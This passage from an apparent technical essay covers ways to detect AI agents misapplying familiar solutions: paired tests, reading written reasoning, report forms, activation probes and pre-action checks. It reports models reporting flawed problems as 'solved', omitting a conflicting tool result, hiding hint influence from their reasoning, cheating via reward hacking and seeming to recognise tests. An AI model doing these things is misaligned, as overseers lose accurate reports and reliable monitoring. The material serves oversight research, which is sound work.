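Replaying an incident in simulation can sometimes help an investigator tell whether the system could have handled the situation at all, much as a context-shifted control can in the laboratory. Cruise ran simulations of comparable situations and reported that with its updated software the car would have stayed still on 2 October.

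That is more than most accident investigations can offer, but a car programmed never to move after a collision would also pass this test. The investigator also needs to replay ordinary side collisions to see whether the car still pulls over when it should.

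## How to detect a misapplied solution

An accident investigation can reveal a misapplied solution, but only after the harm is done and only from whatever records exist. To catch the problem earlier, people can test the system before using it, read its written reasoning or final report, examine its internal activity, or make it check its assumptions just before it acts. These methods reveal different things, and nearly all of them work poorly when the solution depends on a condition nobody has thought of.

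### Testing before use

Suppose a company wants to know whether its maintenance agent will restart services that hold unsaved work. It can build a test in six steps:

1. Write down the solution and the condition it depends on. Here, restarting a slow service is harmless if its memory holds nothing that anyone needs.
2. Write a familiar-looking case where the condition holds, then change one fact so that it doesn't. The alert and dashboard stay the same, but a line in the service's settings changes from "save drafts to disk" to "keep drafts in memory". The agent can read the settings, but nothing tells it to.
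3. Make sure that each version has only one right action. Saving the drafts first must cost something, such as an hour offline, or an agent could do it every time and never be wrong.
4. Write context-shifted versions of both cases. A designer's drawing program has frozen, and its settings show whether it saves pictures to disk or keeps them in memory.
5. Ask several people who don't know the intended answers what the right action is, and drop any scenario on which they disagree.
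6. Settle the list of scenarios before the agent sees any of them. Then run each one several times and score what happened to the drafts, not what the agent said about them.

The second and fifth steps take the most work. When Li and colleagues built CORE-100, they kept the two versions of each scenario within two words of each other in length. Only 4 of the 100 pairs they checked from their earlier benchmark, HOB, met this standard. They also paid 22 raters $35 an hour and discarded 41 candidate scenarios.

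The table shows some patterns the company might find. The percentages, which are invented, show how often the agent saves the work before restarting or closing the program.

| Company service, unsaved work | Company service, work on disk | Drawing program, unsaved work | Drawing program, work on disk | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 95% | 5% | The agent responds to the condition in both settings. |
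| 20% | 5% | 95% | 5% | It has the skill, but the familiar setting leads it to misapply the restart. |
| 20% | 5% | 20% | 5% | It lacks the skill or doesn't read the settings. |
| 95% | 90% | 95% | 90% | It nearly always saves, whether or not it needs to. |
| 95% | 5% | 20% | 5% | It has learned a rule for these services that doesn't carry over, perhaps from a leaked copy of the test. |

In the second row, selectivity is 0.15 for the company's services and 0.90 for the drawing program. In the third row it is 0.15 for both.

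Paraphrases are easy to add. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) uses paraphrased mathematics problems to separate recall from reasoning. A model that recalls an answer should keep giving it after a small edit that changes the meaning, but may fail when the same question appears in other words. A model that reasons should do the opposite. For the company, paraphrases also show how much the agent's choices vary when nothing relevant has changed. If the agent changes its action as often after a paraphrase as after the edit to the settings, the edit probably didn't cause the change.

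A small test can't rule out a rare failure. If the agent handles all of 30 independent scenarios correctly, its true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 10%. Handling 300 correctly would lower that limit to 1%. Repeated runs of one scenario aren't independent, so they don't count as separate scenarios.

Yang and Wang allowed up to 45 minutes for each reply to their engineering problems, so one run of 30 pairs could take 45 hours per model. They recommend repeating both halves of a test whenever the model, the service that runs it or the answer format changes.

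### Reading the written reasoning

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, and a reviewer can search it for assumptions that fit an earlier case but not the new task. The agent in the invented example might write that a restart will only clear temporary data. The reviewer checks whether each factual statement is supported by the new task or by something the agent looked up. If it isn't, the reviewer asks whether it was true of an earlier case. The people who checked the unpuzzles could do this because they knew the original puzzles. If a habit comes from a model's training, the reviewer may have no earlier case to compare.

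Automated graders are only moderately good at classifying errors in the steps of a solution. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues used GPT-4o to do this for puzzle solutions, and it agreed with human annotators 71% of the time on a sample of 50 solutions. A separate grader that judged only final answers agreed with people about 96% of the time. If the 71% refers to the five main categories, two graders assigning them at random in the observed proportions would agree on about a third of the steps. The figure doesn't show how often people agree with each other.

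In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026), two people read 500 passages in which a model continued from a planted error, and judged whether the model had ignored the error, corrected it or followed it to a wrong answer. They agreed on 97.4% of the passages. The study's automatic labels matched their final judgement only 76% of the time, and most of the mismatches were ignored errors labelled as corrected. Among passages that ended in a right answer, changing the grading model's instructions raised the share labelled "ignored" from 4% to 89%. Anyone who relies on an automated grader should therefore try several sets of instructions and check a sample by hand.

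Even perfect grading of a model's written reasoning helps only if that reasoning affects the answer. Jia and Mu tested whether it does, using problems that a model had already solved. They altered one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step and had the model continue from there. A model that relies on what it has written should then tend to reach a wrong answer.

| Share of planted errors that led to a wrong answer | Easy mathematics | Exam questions | Harder reasoning |
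|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

The kind of error might explain the difference, since the planted errors were altered numbers in the easy mathematics and mostly false statements elsewhere. But when Jia and Mu altered numbers in hard arithmetic problems, Gemma went wrong 64.5% of the time. The rate for harder reasoning is probably too high, because in a random sample human readers found a rate of 24% where the automatic labels gave 44%. The human readers found 15% for exam questions and 0% for easy mathematics, so the order of the three categories is unchanged.

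This makes misapplied solutions harder to detect. Tasks that look familiar are often ones the system usually gets right, and on such tasks Gemma's and Llama's written reasoning had the least effect on the answer. A maintenance agent's notes could therefore look sound but have little to do with why it restarted the service. However, all three models were small and researchers planted the errors, so the results may not apply to mistakes that large models make on their own.

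Errors planted a quarter of the way through the reasoning led to wrong answers 33.5% of the time, compared with 22.5% for those planted three-quarters of the way through, partly because more steps remained after the early errors. A reviewer with little time should probably start with the opening assumptions.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) compares the reasoning steps that a model acting as judge rates as important with the steps that actually influence the answer. Even the larger judges were poor at identifying the influential steps. Reading the reasoning may still help, because models that ended up with a wrong answer were rarely committed to it from the start. Such early commitment occurred in 1 to 3% of responses from models without extended thinking and 12.4% from a model with it. But when the question included a hint, such as an expert's supposed opinion, a small thinking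 model mostly wrote steps that had no real influence. A strong resemblance to a past case might have the same effect.

A model's written reasoning also omits some of what influences its answer. Jia and Mu cite a 2025 study in which reasoning models relied on a hint but mentioned it less than 20% of the time. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) tested 15 models with cues about which option someone preferred. All 15 were less likely to state that they would act on the preference when the cue was implicit, or when it came from a tool's output instead of the user's message. An agent often receives stored records similarly, through a search tool and without an explicit instruction to copy them. Its written reasoning may therefore be especially likely to omit the influence of those records, although the study tested preferences rather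 than past solutions.

Newer models may give reviewers even less written reasoning to read. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

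### Reading the final report

Someone who sees only the final report relies on the system to disclose what it noticed. As seen in the engineering problems, a model can point out a flaw in a problem and still report the problem as "solved". A report form should therefore have separate fields for whether the task was possible as stated, what the system assumed, and whether the answer applies to the original task or a corrected one.

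The choice of statuses also affects the results. In Yang and Wang's retest, a "flawed" status with fields for the defect made three of four Claude models reject flawed problems significantly more often, but three of the four solved fewer valid problems. To weigh these effects, we can count the pairs in which a model solved the valid version and rejected the flawed one.

| Model | Both right, "cannot solve" offered | Both right, "flawed" offered |
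|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (30 pairs) | 12 | 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (30 pairs) | 8 | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (30 pairs) | 26 | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (16 pairs) | 0 | 7 |

By this measure, the new form helped three models a lot, but Sonnet 5.5 scored one pair lower. Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 also rejected two valid problems each, which they hadn't done before. The form costs almost nothing to introduce, but a company that adopts it should also check how well the system still handles ordinary tasks.

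The form introduced the new status and the extra fields at the same time, so it is unclear which part helped. In an earlier comparison, with nine pairs and five models, the form alone and an instruction to check for flaws each produced 43 rejections out of 45. Yang and Wang did not try a third status, such as "solved after changing an assumption".

A rejection was much more informative than a "solved" status. The models in the first round, apart from GPT-OSS-120B, named the planted flaw in 275 of 279 rejections. But no form can reveal a flaw that the system never noticed. An agent that doesn't know about the contracts will truthfully report that it restarted the service and that response times are back to normal.

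### Reading internal activity

Engineers with access to a model's weights can also examine its activations, the numbers it computes in each layer as it processes text. According to Lindsey, Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted its focus from fully explaining how networks work toward research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, partly because outputs and written reasoning may become harder to monitor.

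One common tool is a probe, a small program trained to recognise a pattern in a model's activations. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect reward hacking, in which a model earns credit by cheating on its task. These probes use little enough computation to run in real time. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered monitoring system that begins with probes, followed by a reviewing model, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and then a human response.

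A probe can itself learn a shortcut. One of Jia and Mu's probes appeared to identify with 99.9% accuracy whether a model would ignore, correct or follow a planted error. But its training labels partly reflected which kind of error the researchers had planted, and with better labels its accuracy fell to 75.0%. Another probe, which detected only ignored errors, matched human labels 66.7% of the time, compared with 60.6% for always giving the same answer.

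Researchers are also studying whether probes can identify a model's method or mistakes early. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) uses a probe to predict whether a model will derive an answer or try every possibility, based on activations between the start of its reasoning and 1,500 words or word fragments later. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) tests whether probes can find the step after which a model no longer recovers from an error. Predicting the method isn't enough to detect a misapplied solution, because a method that suits one task may not suit another.

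Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, present a tool that describes activations in ordinary sentences. One copy of the model writes a description of an activation, and part of a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions:

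score = 1 − (reconstruction error) / (error from always guessing the average activation)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and the finished tools scored 0.6 to 0.8.

One of their cases comes close to a misapplied solution. Claude Opus 4.6 had to use a calculation tool for an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then returned to it. A second method, which estimates how much different internal features contribute to an output, supported this explanation. As in a misapplied solution, the model favored an answer it already had over new information, but here that answer was correct and came from the same problem, not from a past case.

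The descriptions also contain invented details, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues check them against the original text and put more trust in general themes and in claims that recur across neighbouring words. Unreliable details are a serious limitation here, because whether a solution is misapplied often depends on one specific fact, such as where a program keeps its drafts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report a simpler tool that reads out concepts from a model's intermediate layers. It might show whether an agent represents the concept "unsaved" while planning a restart, but they describe their work as preliminary.

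Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found signs that Opus 4.6 recognised when it was being tested, even when it didn't say so. An agent that behaves carefully in a company's test may therefore be less careful in real use.

The UK government's AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) lists mistakes among what monitoring may need to detect. Goodfire's probes and OpenAI's system were built to detect misbehaviour, which may be easier to see in activations than mistakes. A model that cheats probably represents that it is cheating, but one that misapplies a solution may represent nothing unusual.

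CORE-100 could provide a direct test, and Li and colleagues call probing pairs like theirs a natural next step. Researchers could look for models that recommend carrying both the couch and the lamp, then check whether a probe trained on other scenarios can identify the too-heavy item from the activations. If it can, the model has the relevant information but isn't using it, and a monitor could raise an alarm. A failed probe is harder to interpret, because the information may be missing or the probe may be too weak to find it. Probing also can't reveal that the drafts are at risk if the agent never looked up where they were.

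### Checking conditions before acting

Software can also stop an agent just before an action that can't be undone and make it list the conditions that would make the action safe. The agent should base the list on what the action will do, not on the past case, because the old logs don't record why the restarts were safe. A restart erases memory and disconnects users, so the agent should check what the memory holds, whether a copy exists and who is connected.

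The agent then has to look up each answer, and the software should record the result of the lookup instead of the agent's claim that the conditions are met. For the contract service, a query that found forty unsaved drafts would block the restart. A second model that hasn't seen the proposed solution could list the conditions, because a first idea can bias the search for objections, as it did for the chess players.

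The evidence that this would work for agents is indirect. Listing the necessary conditions did not reliably improve selectivity on CORE-100, but the models Li and colleagues tested were choosing between two written options and had nothing to look up. For an agent, most of the benefit would probably come from looking up whether the conditions hold. A fair test would use paired tasks that include an irreversible step, compare agents that only list conditions with agents that also check them, and count needless delays as well as lost work.

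Checks take time, and the agent may not be able to look up every condition. Making the action reversible is better where possible. If the software had copied each service's memory to disk before restarting it, the contracts would have survived even if nobody had thought of them.

### Why most alarms may be false

All of these checks will sometimes flag a solution that was fine. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent takes 10,000 actions and misapplies a solution in 2% of them. A check catches 80% of the misapplied solutions and wrongly flags 5% of the other actions. It then catches 160 of the 200 misapplied solutions and raises 490 false alarms, so the share of alarms that are right is:

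160 / (160 + 490) = 0.25

Only about one in four alarms is correct, and the check still misses 40 misapplied solutions. Changing one number at a time shows which one most affects the share of correct alarms.

| Change | Misapplied solutions caught | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 160 of 200 | 490 | 25% |
| The check catches 95% | 190 of 200 | 490 | 28% |
| It wrongly flags 1% | 160 of 200 | 98 | 62% |
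| The agent misapplies a solution in 0.2% of actions | 16 of 20 | 499 | 3% |
| The agent misapplies a solution in 50% of actions | 4,000 of 5,000 | 250 | 94% |

The last row resembles a test built from minimal pairs, in which the usual solution is wrong in half the cases. When the check flags a misapplied solution, it would be right 94% of the time in such a test but only 25% of the time in the agent's real work. Minimal pairs can still measure what share of misapplied solutions the check catches and how often it raises a false alarm. To estimate how often the agent misapplies solutions in real work, the company would have to examine a random sample of the agent's actions there.

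A check can be worth using even if most of its alarms are false. If a person needs five minutes to deal with each alarm, the 650 alarms take about 54 hours, or 20 minutes for each misapplied solution caught. Those 20 minutes are worth spending to save forty contracts, but not to prevent a slight delay. People who see three false alarms for every real one may also start approving actions without checking them.

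A second check can filter the alarms from the first. If it is just as accurate and its mistakes are independent, it keeps 128 of the 160 real alarms and only about 25 of the 490 false ones, so 84% of the remaining alarms are real. But the number of missed misapplied solutions rises from 40 to 72. The mistakes are also unlikely to be independent if both checks use the same evidence. For example, a review of the agent's notes and a probe of its activations could both miss drafts that the agent never looked for, while a query to the contract service would find them.
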